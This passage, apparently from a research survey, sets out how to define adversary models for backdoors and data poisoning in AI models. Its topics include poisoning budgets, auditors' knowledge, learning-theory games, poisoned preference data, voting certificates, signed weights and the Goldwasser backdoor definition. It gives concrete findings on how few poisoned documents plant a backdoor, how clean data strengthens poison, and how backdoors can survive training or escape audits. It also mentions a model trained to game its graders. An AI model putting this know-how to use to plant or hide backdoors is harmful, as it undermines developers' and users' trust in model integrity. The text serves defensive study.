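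The channels should match the attacker's position. Someone who publishes web pages can choose inputs, and perhaps their answers, but cannot edit the weights. A contractor who trains the model could use any of the first four channels. The author of a software library could tamper with the random number generator without taking part in the training. Li and colleagues add two positions that are easy to overlook. One is the publisher of an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users download and merge into their own model. The other is the customer of a fine-tuning service, who can upload data and query the resulting model but never sees the weights.

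### Budgets

Researchers usually state a poisoning budget as a fraction of the training data, which can be misleading. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A defender who assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage would have expected the largest model to require about twenty times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

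But the number of poisoned examples alone isn't enough either. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. A second model trained on only these poisoned lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists, written for prompts without the name, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. The ordinary lists apparently taught it to associate German with the name rather than with the task. Without them, even twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4% of the time.

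When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the data poisoned and fell to zero with all of it poisoned. A tester who tried only the maximum amount of poisoned data would have concluded that the attack fails. The definition should therefore let the attacker use any number of examples up to a limit. It should also state the size of the whole dataset and what the rest of it contains.

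Papers on fine-tuning attacks usually measure the attacker's budget in harmful examples, training steps and hardware. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tests attacks that use between 5 and 100 harmful examples. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) allows the attacker about 100 examples and one processor with 80 GB of memory. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) includes a defence trained against simulated attacks of 300 steps, and its adaptive tests run for 2,000. Tests should give the attacker a larger budget than the defence was trained against, as these do, but the results still don't show what would happen after 20,000 steps.

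Hitting time is the number of updates an attacker needs to reach a stated level of harmful performance, not counting any work done beforehand. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, attacked a model whose developers had filtered harmful material out of its training data. After 293 updates, the model answered 58.5% of the attacker's training questions correctly. When the researchers first rescaled some of the weights, it reached 69.3% in the same number of updates. The rescaling took a single pass over those weights and left the model's outputs unchanged. An adversary model that limits updates should also state what preparation the attacker may do and how much compute it takes.

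This example also shows why the number of weights changed is a poor budget on its own. The rescaling altered every weight in the affected parts of the model without changing its behaviour, whereas a much smaller edit can plant a backdoor. A limit on changed weights makes most sense when something enforces it, such as a provider that runs the fine-tuning and freezes some weights.

Stating a budget in money lets readers compare unlike resources, such as data, computation and staff. Prices change quickly, though, so the definition should also give the quantity of each resource.

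The adversary model also needs to set limits on the auditor's queries, computation and time. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators get anywhere from no time to more than 20 business days with a model before its release. Two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Bounds for one particular model

Asymptotic guarantees describe what happens as some size n grows, so they may not cover a particular model. Suppose a theorem limits an attacker's advantage to n^10/2^(n/100). This bound is negligible in the technical sense, and at n = 100,000 it is about 10^-251. But at n = 1,000 it is about 10^27, which gives no protection because a probability can never exceed 1 anyway.

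Under a concrete bound, any attacker who runs for at most t steps and makes at most q queries has an advantage of at most ε, where t, q and ε are specific numbers. For example, a developer might claim that no auditor with 10,000 queries and 1,000 processor-hours can tell two particular models apart with an advantage above 0.01. Such a claim is harder to prove, but a reader can compare its limits with a real auditor's resources.

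Kaneko's work has examples of both difficulties. One hidden rule in the experiments relies on a problem that cryptographers believe is hard when the secret is long enough. The secret had only 16 entries, so that belief doesn't apply here. Kaneko relies instead on the fact that standard training methods are known to have difficulty with rules of this form. Kaneko also proves that a defender can learn a hidden rule from roughly d/ε labelled examples, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the permitted error. If d is about 8 billion, roughly the number of weights in the models tested, the bound comes to 80 billion examples for an error of 10%. In the experiments, defenders with 10,000 example triggers learned a simple rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. The bound is correct but, as Kaneko notes, loose for models of this size.

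Anyone who states a concrete bound must also specify which models it covers. Rosati and colleagues distinguish between guarantees that hold for every released model, guarantees that hold on average across releases, and guarantees that hold with a stated probability. An average can hide a serious weakness. If nine releases out of ten withstand 1,111 updates and the tenth withstands only one, the average is still 1,000.

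### Who knows what, and who moves last

NIST observes that stronger attackers have often broken defences that researchers published after testing them against weak attackers. A definition should normally follow Kerckhoffs's rule by letting the attacker study the defence and adapt to it, and by keeping only the defender's random choices secret.

The auditor's knowledge matters just as much. Lamerton and Roger tested auditors at five levels of information. Auditors using five standard black-box techniques detected nothing at the first three levels, even when they knew the condition that activated the hidden loyalty. Once they knew which politician the model favoured, the best technique worked in about 5 of 30 attempts (17%) on one model. An auditor without this information could try every combination of politician and condition, but testing 200 politicians under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations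 per combination, would take 200,000 conversations.

Who wins can depend on which side knows the other's choice. Suppose an attacker picks one trigger t from 1,000 possibilities, and an auditor picks a list S of 100 to test. The auditor wins if t is in S. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there exists".

1. **The auditor knows the trigger.** The auditor puts it on the list and always wins: ∀t ∃S such that t ∈ S.
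2. **The list is fixed and public.** The attacker picks one of the other 900 triggers, so the auditor always loses: ∀S ∃t such that t ∉ S.
3. **The list is random and secret.** Whatever the attacker picks, the auditor wins 10% of the time: ∃D ∀t such that Pr[t ∈ S] = 1/10, where D is the probability distribution from which the auditor draws S.

The auditor can't improve on 10% in the third case. Each list covers a tenth of the triggers, so if some triggers are on the list more than 10% of the time, others must be on it less than 10% of the time, and the attacker can pick one of those. The auditor may publish D in advance, but the list must stay secret until the attacker has chosen a trigger.

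The three cases have the same budget and differ only in what each side knows. The side that chooses last, knowing the other's choice, has the advantage, and its choice comes second in the formulas. This order need not be chronological. An attacker who plants a trigger in January effectively moves second if the auditor's list for June was already public.

A theorem about detecting backdoors can be almost empty if its quantifiers are in the wrong order. An auditor needs a single detector that works for every backdoored model in some class. "For every backdoored model there exists an efficient detector" is a weaker claim. It is true of any backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase, because a detector could have that phrase built in, but the auditor wouldn't know which detector to use.

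The definition also has to cover repeated audits. Ten audits of the same model with non-overlapping lists would test all 1,000 triggers and be certain to succeed. If the attacker can change the trigger between audits, each fresh random list again has only a 10% chance. Some definitions assume the trigger is chosen at random, which helps the defender because even a fixed public list then succeeds 10% of the time. In data poisoning, it also matters whether the random choices made in training are public or private.

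### Worst-case attackers and attackers who weigh costs

A worst-case definition lets the attacker do anything within the budget, however strange or self-damaging, but many real attackers have something to lose. If an audit has a 10% chance of catching an attacker who gains G when undetected and loses L when caught, the attacker benefits on average only if 0.9G is greater than 0.1L. The audit therefore deters anyone who would lose more than nine times what they stand to gain.

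*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes modeling AI oversight as a Stackelberg security game. The defender first commits to a plan, which may be random, for using limited resources. The attacker sees the plan, but not the outcome of any random draw, and attacks the target that gives it the highest expected payoff. Each side has two payoffs for each target, one if the defender is protecting it and one if not. US air marshals, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to plan patrols.

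Suppose a developer buys training data from two suppliers and can check only one delivery a month. A successful attack through supplier A is worth 6 to the attacker, one through supplier B is worth 2, and a failed attack is worth nothing. If the developer always checks A, the attacker uses B and gains 2. If the developer tosses a fair coin to decide which supplier to check, the attacker uses A and gains 3 on average. The developer's best plan is to check A three-quarters of the time and B the rest, which leaves the attacker with an average of 1.5 from either supplier.

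In practice the attacker corrupts the data before anyone checks it, but Kim and colleagues treat the defender as moving first because attackers can often learn which samples or workers a company tends to recheck. They call this a conservative design principle, since a plan that works despite a partial leak should also work when nothing leaks. The principle doesn't protect a defender who misjudges what the attacker wants. If an attack through supplier B were actually worth 10, checking A three-quarters of the time would leave the attacker with an average gain of 7.5. Kim and colleagues list estimating payoffs as an open problem, which noisy data and colluding workers make harder.

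Models in which attackers weigh possible gains against losses are useful for deciding where to send a limited number of inspectors, especially when the possible attackers are contractors or data workers who could lose their jobs or face prosecution. They work poorly for anonymous attackers. Someone who downloads a published model and fine-tunes it at home may lose nothing by failing, so a 10% chance of failure would not deter them. Worst-case models are better for published weights, which a developer can't recall, and for any harm too severe to rely on a guess about the attacker's motives. Claims that a backdoor is undetectable also need a worst-case definition, in which the auditor, rather than the attacker, may try anything.

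You can combine the two approaches by using costs to set the attacker's budget and then assuming the worst case within it. *Gradient Immunity* justifies its limit of one processor and about 100 examples by arguing that a richer attacker could train or adapt another model instead. This argument is reasonable if a comparable model without safeguards is available, but less convincing for the most capable models, because building a comparable one would cost far more than a larger fine-tuning run.

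### A template for adversary models

A complete adversary model fills in every field below. "None" and "unlimited" are acceptable entries, but a blank is not.

| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Parties | Who attacks, who defends, who audits, and whether the developer might be the attacker |
| System | The model or family of models, its size, and any connected software |
| Winning condition | The test for success, its threshold, who judges it and how often the judge errs |
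| Usefulness and stealth | The performance the attacker must preserve, and how rarely the hidden behaviour may appear by accident |
| Baseline | What the attacker could achieve without the attack, or the auditor by guessing |
| Attacker's access | Each item the attacker can see: outputs, weights, data, code, description of the defence |
| Installation channels | Each route the attacker can use, and which parts of training remain honest |
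| Attacker's budget | Upper limits on examples, updates, computation, queries or money, including preparation |
| Auditor's access | Each item the auditor receives, including any trusted copy, and which items could be forged |
| Auditor's budget | Upper limits on queries, computation and working days, per audit or in total |
| Prior knowledge | What each side knows about the other's methods, goals and likely targets |
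| Order of moves | Who commits first, what the other side sees before choosing, and whether either may adapt or repeat |
| Randomness | Who makes each random choice, and when the other side learns it |
| Attacker's motives | Any strategy within the budget, or the best response to stated payoffs |
| Quantifiers | Whether the claim covers every model and attacker, an average, or a stated probability |
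| Bound | The maximum advantage in numbers, or an asymptotic statement labelled as such |
| Assumptions | Every unproved assumption, such as the hardness of a mathematical problem |
| Exclusions | Attacks that the definition leaves out, with the reason for each |

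## Defining attacks through poisoned training data

Learning theorists have defined a security game for data poisoning that fills in most fields of an adversary model, and have worked out how much damage its attacker can do. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who can alter some of the records a bank uses to train its model. The applicant wants one application approved and doesn't care how the model treats anyone else. This is called instance-targeted poisoning.

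### The instance-targeted game

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) defines the poisoning game in five steps. The poisoning budget η is the fraction of training examples that the attacker may change.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of examples, each consisting of an input x and a label y, which is 0 or 1.
2. Chance draws n training examples and one target example (x, y), all independently from D.
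3. The attacker sees the training examples and the target, and replaces up to ηn of the training examples with anything it likes.
4. The learner receives the altered training set, without knowing the target, and outputs a rule.
5. The learner wins if its rule gives x the label y. Otherwise the attacker wins.

The attacker has unlimited computing time and knows the learning algorithm. But it doesn't pick the target, so the learner's error is an average over the inputs that D produces.

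In the older game of malicious noise, which Valiant introduced in 1985 and Kearns and Li later developed, the attacker is weaker because it doesn't know the target and chance decides which examples it controls. It can therefore add bad examples but can't choose which honest ones to remove. Suppose ten records out of 100,000 determine how the bank's model treats our applicant. With a budget of 0.01%, an instance-targeted attacker can replace all ten. Under malicious noise with the same budget, the probability that the attacker controls all ten is 10^-40.

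### When some rule fits the data perfectly

Hanneke and colleagues proved that if some rule in the learner's class labels every honest example correctly, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is dη, up to a constant factor, where d is the VC dimension of the class. For d = 10 and η = 0.0001, dη is 0.001, or 0.1%.

An example shows why no learner can do much better. Suppose the attacker may replace 100 of a million training examples. Ten rare kinds of input account for about 80 examples each, and the class contains a rule for every possible labelling of these ten kinds. If the target is one of the rare kinds, the attacker can usually replace every training example of that kind. The learner then has to guess, and is wrong half the time. The rare kinds make up 0.08% of all inputs, so the attacker forces an error of about 0.04%.

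The learner can guarantee an error of this order by partitioning its data and taking a vote. It splits the million examples into 700 groups of about 1,430, trains a separate model on each group, and gives the answer that most of the models choose. An attacker who replaces 100 examples can spoil at most 100 models. The wrong label needs 350 votes to win, so the attack can succeed only if at least 250 models were already wrong about the target. The best learners have an average error of about d/m when trained on m examples, which is 0.7% here. If an average of 0.7% of the models are wrong about a target, then 250 or more can be wrong on at most about 2% of targets.

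This guarantee of 2% is twenty times dη, so a bound that gives only the order can omit a large constant factor. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, and they describe the gap between their upper and lower bounds as large.

### When no rule fits perfectly

Real data rarely fit any rule perfectly, since two applicants with identical records may differ in whether they repay. In this setting, researchers measure excess error, which is how much worse the learner does than the best rule in its class. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the best guaranteed excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and η = 0.0001, √(dη) is about 3.2%, or 32 times dη.

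The square root comes from a problem about a coin that lands heads with probability p. The learner sees n tosses and has to guess the result of one more. The attacker sees all the tosses, including the one to be guessed, and may alter a fraction η of the n tosses before the learner sees them. Without an attack, a learner with enough tosses can guess the more likely side and be wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p).

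Let F(p) be the probability that the learner guesses heads after seeing unaltered tosses, and let η again be 0.0001. A good learner should usually guess heads when p = 0.51 and tails when p = 0.49, so suppose F(0.51) is at least 90% and F(0.49) is at most 10%. (A learner that falls short of this loses at least 0.2 percentage points at one of those values even without an attack.) F must then rise by at least 80 percentage points between 0.49 and 0.51. If we divide this range into 100 steps of width 0.0002, F must rise by at least 0.8 points in one of them.

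The attacker picks a coin in the middle of that step. By altering one toss in 10,000, it can make the coin look like one from either end of the step. It makes whichever side is the wrong answer look slightly likelier than it is, which raises the learner's error by at least 0.4 points. If η were 100 times smaller, the range from 0.5 − √η to 0.5 + √η would contain 1,000 steps instead of 100, so the damage would fall only tenfold.

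With d coins, each accounts for about 1/d of the tosses. An attacker who spends the whole budget on the target's coin can alter a fraction dη of that coin's tosses, which gives an excess error of order √(dη). Collecting more data doesn't eliminate this error. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that for every learner there is one distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes.

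### Why the learner must make random choices

A deterministic learner, which makes no random choices, can do far worse than these rates suggest. Suppose it sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and guesses whichever side came up more often. The number of heads is within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time, so an attacker who can alter 1% of the tosses can nearly always decide which side has the majority. The learner is then wrong about 98% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has a weakness of this kind, and that the budget needed to exploit it shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

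The learner can protect itself by picking 100 of the tosses at random and using their majority. On average, the attacker has altered one of those 100, and altering one toss changes the majority only about 8% of the time, so the attack raises the learner's error by about eight percentage points instead of 48.

Small random samples don't protect every kind of learner, because some change their answers sharply when a few examples change. For a class of m rules, Chornomaz and colleagues instead have the learner choose a rule h at random with probability proportional to

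exp(−t·L(h)),

where L(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong. Replacing a fraction η of the examples changes each L(h) by at most η, so it changes each rule's probability by a factor of at most e^(2tη). A small t makes the choice stable, and a large t makes it accurate. The balance is at t = √(ln m/η). With 1,000 rules and η = 0.0001, t is about 263. The attacker can then change a rule's probability by at most about 5%, and the chosen rule's average error on the training data is at most 2.6 points above that of the best rule. The technique comes from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can influence a result.

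### Showing the attacker the random choices

Randomness is private if the attacker can't see the learner's random choices before poisoning the data, and public if it can. Chornomaz and colleagues showed how to turn any learner that relies on private randomness into one that does just as well with public randomness. This is surprising because a learner whose random choices are known behaves like a deterministic one, so publishing the choices might be expected to remove their benefit.

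Suppose the original learner labels the target 1 with probability 0.62, and the correct label is 1. The attacker can lower this probability to 0.58 but no further. The new learner draws a single random number r between 0 and 1, calculates the original learner's probability for the training set it received, and answers 1 if r is no greater than that probability. The attack changes the answer only if r falls between 0.58 and 0.62, which happens 4% of the time. An attacker who sees r knows whether the attack will work, but its best move is still to lower the probability as far as possible.

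The proof requires the learner's random choices r to be drawn independently of the distribution D. An attacker who could choose D after seeing r would face a deterministic learner and could pick a distribution on which it fails. A definition should therefore state what the attacker must fix before it sees r. The theorem also concerns a learner built for this purpose, so it doesn't show that a developer can safely publish the random seed of an ordinary training run.

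### How much the rates tell us about real models

Chornomaz and colleagues also give explicit bounds. The attacker can always force an excess error of at least √(dη)/36 on some distribution, and their learner keeps it below

36·√(dη)·ln(e/(dη)).

For d = 10 and η = 0.0001, the lower bound is about 0.09 percentage points. The upper bound is about 900%, so it guarantees nothing. For the same d, the upper bound falls below 100% only if the attacker controls fewer than about four examples in ten million.

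The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a language model. If d is roughly the number of weights, then for a model with 13 billion weights the upper bound requires η to be below 1/(4d), or about one example in 52 billion. Such a model might train on the equivalent of 155 million documents, so an attacker who changes even one document is outside the theorem. The lower bound applies to some worst-case distribution, which may look nothing like human text.

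The game also leaves out backdoors, however small d is. Step 2 draws the target at random from the same distribution as the training data, where an input containing a secret trigger would almost never come up. A model that misbehaves on every triggered input could therefore have an error close to zero. To cover backdoors, the game would have to let the attacker add a trigger to the target, and it would also need the separate stealth condition that backdoor metrics measure.

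### Counting poisoned documents

Experiments are therefore the main evidence on how much poisoned data an attack on a language model needs. The earlier finding that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size write gibberish after a trigger, and that 100 were not, comes from 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch. They trained models of all four sizes on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, and also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount. They ran each setting three times with different random seeds.

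The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens in the largest model's training data.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse the rest. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. They found the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

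Budgets stated only as fractions can therefore mislead. A developer might claim that a training process withstands poisoning of up to 0.0001% of its documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that is about 155 documents, so the claim doesn't cover an attacker with 250 poisoned documents. A researcher who demonstrates an attack with 0.1% of the data has used about 155,000 documents, which may make the attack look harder than it is.

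Also stating the number of examples avoids both problems, though a fraction is more natural for an attacker who can poison more examples as the dataset grows, such as a supplier who provides 5% of them. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset.

The figure of 250 doesn't carry over to every behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant hidden behaviour in a small AI agent's use of software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success was common only with about 1,000 or more. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. The clean data kept the behaviour conditional on the trigger, and an attacker who used more poisoned than clean examples got a backdoor that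 was easy to catch.

The definition should also state whether the attacker controls where its examples fall in the training order. Models train on batches of examples and update their weights after each batch. Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in fewer batches, perhaps because the model then made fewer updates on poisoned data.

An adversary model should also specify when the tester checks for success. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage, didn't survive later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted by poisoning 2% of the refusal examples worked more than 90% of the time, but later preference training on clean data deactivated it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), by contrast, backdoors planted by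 poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data survived the later stages and worked better in larger models. They rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the models hadn't yet learned the chat format used in deployment, so an auditor who tested only at that point could have missed them.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues trained the model described earlier on poisoned number lists. It learned to answer Michael in German only when the data also included ordinary lists written for other users. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, so extra training time didn't explain the result. When Clarke and colleagues removed all the names, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

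Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so these examples alone don't show which of the two goes with German. The model tends to associate German with the task, the more prominent feature, and so doesn't use German in ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the same task without German, so only the name still predicts it.

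Clarke and colleagues turn this into a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears on triggered prompts is

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the original model's influence, and the researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500 for illustration.

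| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match q | Share of trait L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 6% |

The experiments follow the same pattern. When general instruction data replaced the ordinary lists, the model stopped answering in German. With 100,000 clean lists, it needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour. But the formula doesn't explain why a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the behaviour without clean data once it had 50,000 or more poisoned examples.

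The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label 7. The classifier then labelled 9.8% of test pictures of other digits with the patch as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, this rose to 60.5%. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its graders' scoring criteria under a system prompt that asked it to. Adding clean examples under an ordinary prompt raised the rate of broadly misaligned answers under the original prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%. All the language-model experiments used small models, and nobody has yet tested the effect in pretraining.

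An auditor who trains a test model on a suspicious batch of data and finds nothing wrong can't conclude that the batch is harmless, because its effect may depend on the rest of the dataset. The attacker's winning condition therefore has to refer to a model trained on the whole dataset. If the attacker also supplies the clean examples that contrast with the poisoned ones, these should count towards its budget, even though each is harmless by itself.

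*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a small research model misaligned. A definition that requires poisoned examples to look harmful would exclude such attacks. A better definition identifies poison by who placed it in the dataset and how it changes the trained model. Under that definition, screening is one of the defender's tools, and researchers can measure its error rate.

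### Poisoned preferences

Much safety training relies on preference data, in which each item contains two answers and a judgement about which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model to predict these judgements and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the judgements.

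Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, define the attacker's goal as a target policy π†, which specifies how likely the model should be to give each possible answer. The attacker knows everything about the training process and looks for the smallest set D of extra comparisons such that

‖π† − L(D₀ ∪ D, μ)‖₁ ≤ ε,

where D₀ is the honest data, μ is the model before preference training and L is the training procedure. The distance on the left adds up the differences in probability over all answers, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. For instance, if there is one prompt with two possible answers, the target always gives the first, and the trained model gives it 95% of the time, the distance is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

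This definition gives exact measures of the attacker's success and effort, and Nika and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on the number of comparisons needed. Their results suggest that DPO tends to stay closer to the original model than RLHF does when the attacker's target is far from that model. The proofs assume simple mathematical forms for rewards and policies. They also assume that the attacker can construct a pair of answers that differ in any chosen way, which may be difficult with real text.

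The weighting makes the definition unsuitable for backdoors. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, and the target policy differs from honest behaviour only on those prompts, the distance between the two is at most 0.000002. With ε = 0.01, the attacker would win without adding anything to the training data. A definition for backdoors should measure the distance separately on prompts with and without the trigger.

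An attacker who works as a labeller may be able to reverse judgements but not add comparisons. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes that the developer defend against this by removing the K comparisons with the greatest influence on training, or giving them less weight. Removal helps most when the attacker has concentrated on these comparisons.

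### Certificates from voting

Partition and vote can also provide a certificate, which is a proof that no attacker within a stated budget could have changed a particular answer. One changed example affects only one group of data, or shard, and in the worst case it moves the vote of that shard's model from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, the answer therefore withstands k changes whenever

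V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

Suppose that 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a harmful request, and that "Sorry" gets 14 votes, "I" gets 5 and "Sure" gets 1. "Sorry" still wins if an attacker changes four votes, but a fifth change could put "I" ahead by 10 to 9. An attacker who wants "Sure" needs seven changes, because after six "Sorry" still leads by 8 to 7. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, use "stability" to mean that the attacker can't change the output, and "validity" to mean that the attacker can't obtain a specified harmful output.

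Definitions differ in what they count as one change. Ghitu and Wicker count additions and deletions separately, so replacing an example counts as two changes, while in Hanneke and colleagues' game it counts as one.

Ghitu and Wicker used DPO to train three small language models on Anthropic's preference data, which they split into 20 shards. Even a unanimous vote gives a gap of only 20, so no certificate from this rule can cover more than nine changes. The table shows how often the first token was certified as stable and the average number of tokens for which the attacker provably couldn't make the models continue a specified harmful answer.

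| Model | Stable first token, 1 change | Stable first token, 9 changes | Harmful answer blocked, 1 change | Harmful answer blocked, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 20.8 tokens | 9.2 tokens |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 20.5 tokens | 8.2 tokens |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 25.4 tokens | 8.6 tokens |

Voting with a run-off raised first-token stability at nine changes to between 42% and 62%. Longer replies are much harder to certify, because changing one token affects everything that follows. With simple voting, the opening certified as stable averaged about six tokens for one change and less than one for nine. The validity figures concern one exact harmful text, so they don't rule out a paraphrase. Ghitu and Wicker also certify at least 21 tokens at nine changes, but only by treating many prompts together, which forces the attacker to spread its budget across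 them.

Using more shards allows certification against larger poisoning budgets. In a test on choosing software tools, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples into 500 shards, and the median answer was certified against 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

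The number of shards can't grow indefinitely, because each one must contain enough data to learn the task. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that a similar limit applies to every defence. If the most efficient learner needs n clean examples, no defence could withstand more than N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. Certifying a model's answer against 250 poisoned documents would take at least 501 shards. Dividing the 260 billion training tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest model into 501 shards would leave about 520 million tokens in each, and the developer would have to run 501 models to answer each question.

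Voting can still help when the certificate no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than nine examples, using a published attack that makes models mention a chosen person, company or topic. The attack's highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, and voting reduced this to 5.7%. This result covers only one attack and doesn't guarantee that voting would work against others.

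A certificate also doesn't show that an answer is correct, since models that always give the same bad answer are perfectly stable. These certificates cover only the preference data. All 20 models start from the same pretrained model, so if someone planted a backdoor in it, the trigger might make all 20 vote for the attacker's answer, which would then receive the strongest certificate available.

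## Defining tampering by whoever trains or edits the weights

Someone who controls a model's weights can add hidden behaviour directly, without poisoning any data. The right adversary model depends mostly on whether anyone else has an untampered copy. If an intruder edits a sound model on a download site, users can compare their copy with the developer's original, but they have no such reference if the attacker is the contractor who trained the model.

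### Signed weights

A developer can protect a published model with a signed hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. The developer hashes the weights, signs the hash and publishes the signature. Anyone who downloads the weights can hash them again and verify the signature with the developer's public key.

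In the security game, the attacker receives the weights, the public key and the signatures on earlier releases, and wins if a user accepts a file that the developer never signed. To win, the attacker must either forge a signature, as in the forgery game, or find a second file with the same hash as a signed release. The number of weights changed and how well the change is hidden make no difference, so the user doesn't need to know anything about backdoors.

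The guarantee covers only the exact file that the developer signed. Fine-tuning a model or storing its weights with fewer bits changes the hash, so each version and each adapter needs its own signature. A customer who queries a model on somebody else's servers can't check the file. A signature also shows only who released a model, not how they trained it. A dishonest contractor can sign a backdoored model, and an insider can edit the weights just before the developer signs them.

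### Subverted cryptography

Cryptographers have studied dishonest suppliers since the 1990s, when Young and Yung formalised backdoors in cryptographic systems under the name kleptography. Goldwasser and colleagues cite this work as a forerunner of their 2022 paper on backdoors in machine learning. In a kleptographic attack, a device leaks its user's secret key through outputs that look normal. The leak is encrypted with the attacker's public key, so someone who takes the device apart can discover the backdoor but can't use it.

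In 2014 Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway defined algorithm-substitution attacks, in which an attacker replaces an honest encryption program with a subverted one. Their definition uses two games. In one, a tester who knows the user's key but not the attacker's tries to tell the two programs apart. In the other, the attacker tries to do the same using only encrypted messages. The attack works if the attacker can usually tell the programs apart and every efficient tester does little better than guessing.

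One such attack changes only the program's random choices. The subverted program encrypts each message with fresh random numbers until a secret function of the ciphertext equals the next bit of the user's key. This takes two tries on average and leaks one bit per message, so 128 messages are enough to leak a 128-bit key. Every message still decrypts correctly. Bellare and his co-authors also showed that the attack fails against schemes that allow only one valid encryption of each message, because the attacker can't choose among ciphertexts.

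Standards can be subverted too. NIST standardised a random number generator called Dual EC DRBG, and in 2007 Shumow and Ferguson pointed out that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that would let them predict its output. NIST withdrew the generator after documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened suspicions of such a backdoor.

These definitions carry over fairly well to AI models, with the honest training algorithm in place of the honest program and the auditor in place of the tester. But an encryption program has a specification, so a tester can at least check that messages decrypt, whereas nobody can specify the right answer to every input of a trained model. Training also involves an enormous number of random choices, so the attacker has many more of them to manipulate.

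### Train, Backdoor and Activate

The 2022 definition by Goldwasser and colleagues has three efficient algorithms:

- **Train** is the honest training method. It draws labelled examples from a distribution D and returns a classifier h, which labels each input +1 or −1.
- **Backdoor** draws examples from the same distribution and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key, bk.
- **Activate** takes an input x and the key, and returns a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite label. Formally, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), where γ limits the size of the change.

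For models that output a number between −1 and 1, Activate also takes a target of −1 or 1, and the model's output must be within β of that target. This attack is more flexible than a fixed trigger phrase because the key holder can slightly alter almost any input.

The backdoor is undetectable if, for every distribution D, the classifiers from Train and Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable, so that the distinguishing advantage

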